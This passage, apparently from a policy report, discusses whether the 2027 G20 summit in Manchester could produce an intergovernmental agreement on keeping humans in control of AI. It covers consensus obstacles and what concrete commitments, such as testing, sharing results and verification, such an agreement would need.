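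The G20 includes the members that the Call for Control lacked. It consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and accounts for 85% of the world economy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). But its members normally adopt declarations by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could block or weaken the text. When The Economist asked Burnham whether Britain could get Washington and Beijing to agree on supervising AI, he replied that it "feels challenging", according to Hornung's *Burnham* (2026). He also said that British sanctions would keep President Putin away from Manchester.

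To change what anyone does, an agreement between governments must make clear what each of them has promised. Every G20 member could endorse the principle that humans must keep control of AI and then carry on as before. A more demanding agreement would specify which models it covered, who would test them, which governments would see the results, and what would happen if a model failed. It would not have to be legally binding, but other countries would need some way to check whether a member had kept its promises.

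By the start of December 2026, the Call for Control imposed no specific duties on its signatories, and the Manchester Compact had no agreed text or signatories. The standards promised before the Miami meeting could give other governments something definite to accept, change or refuse.
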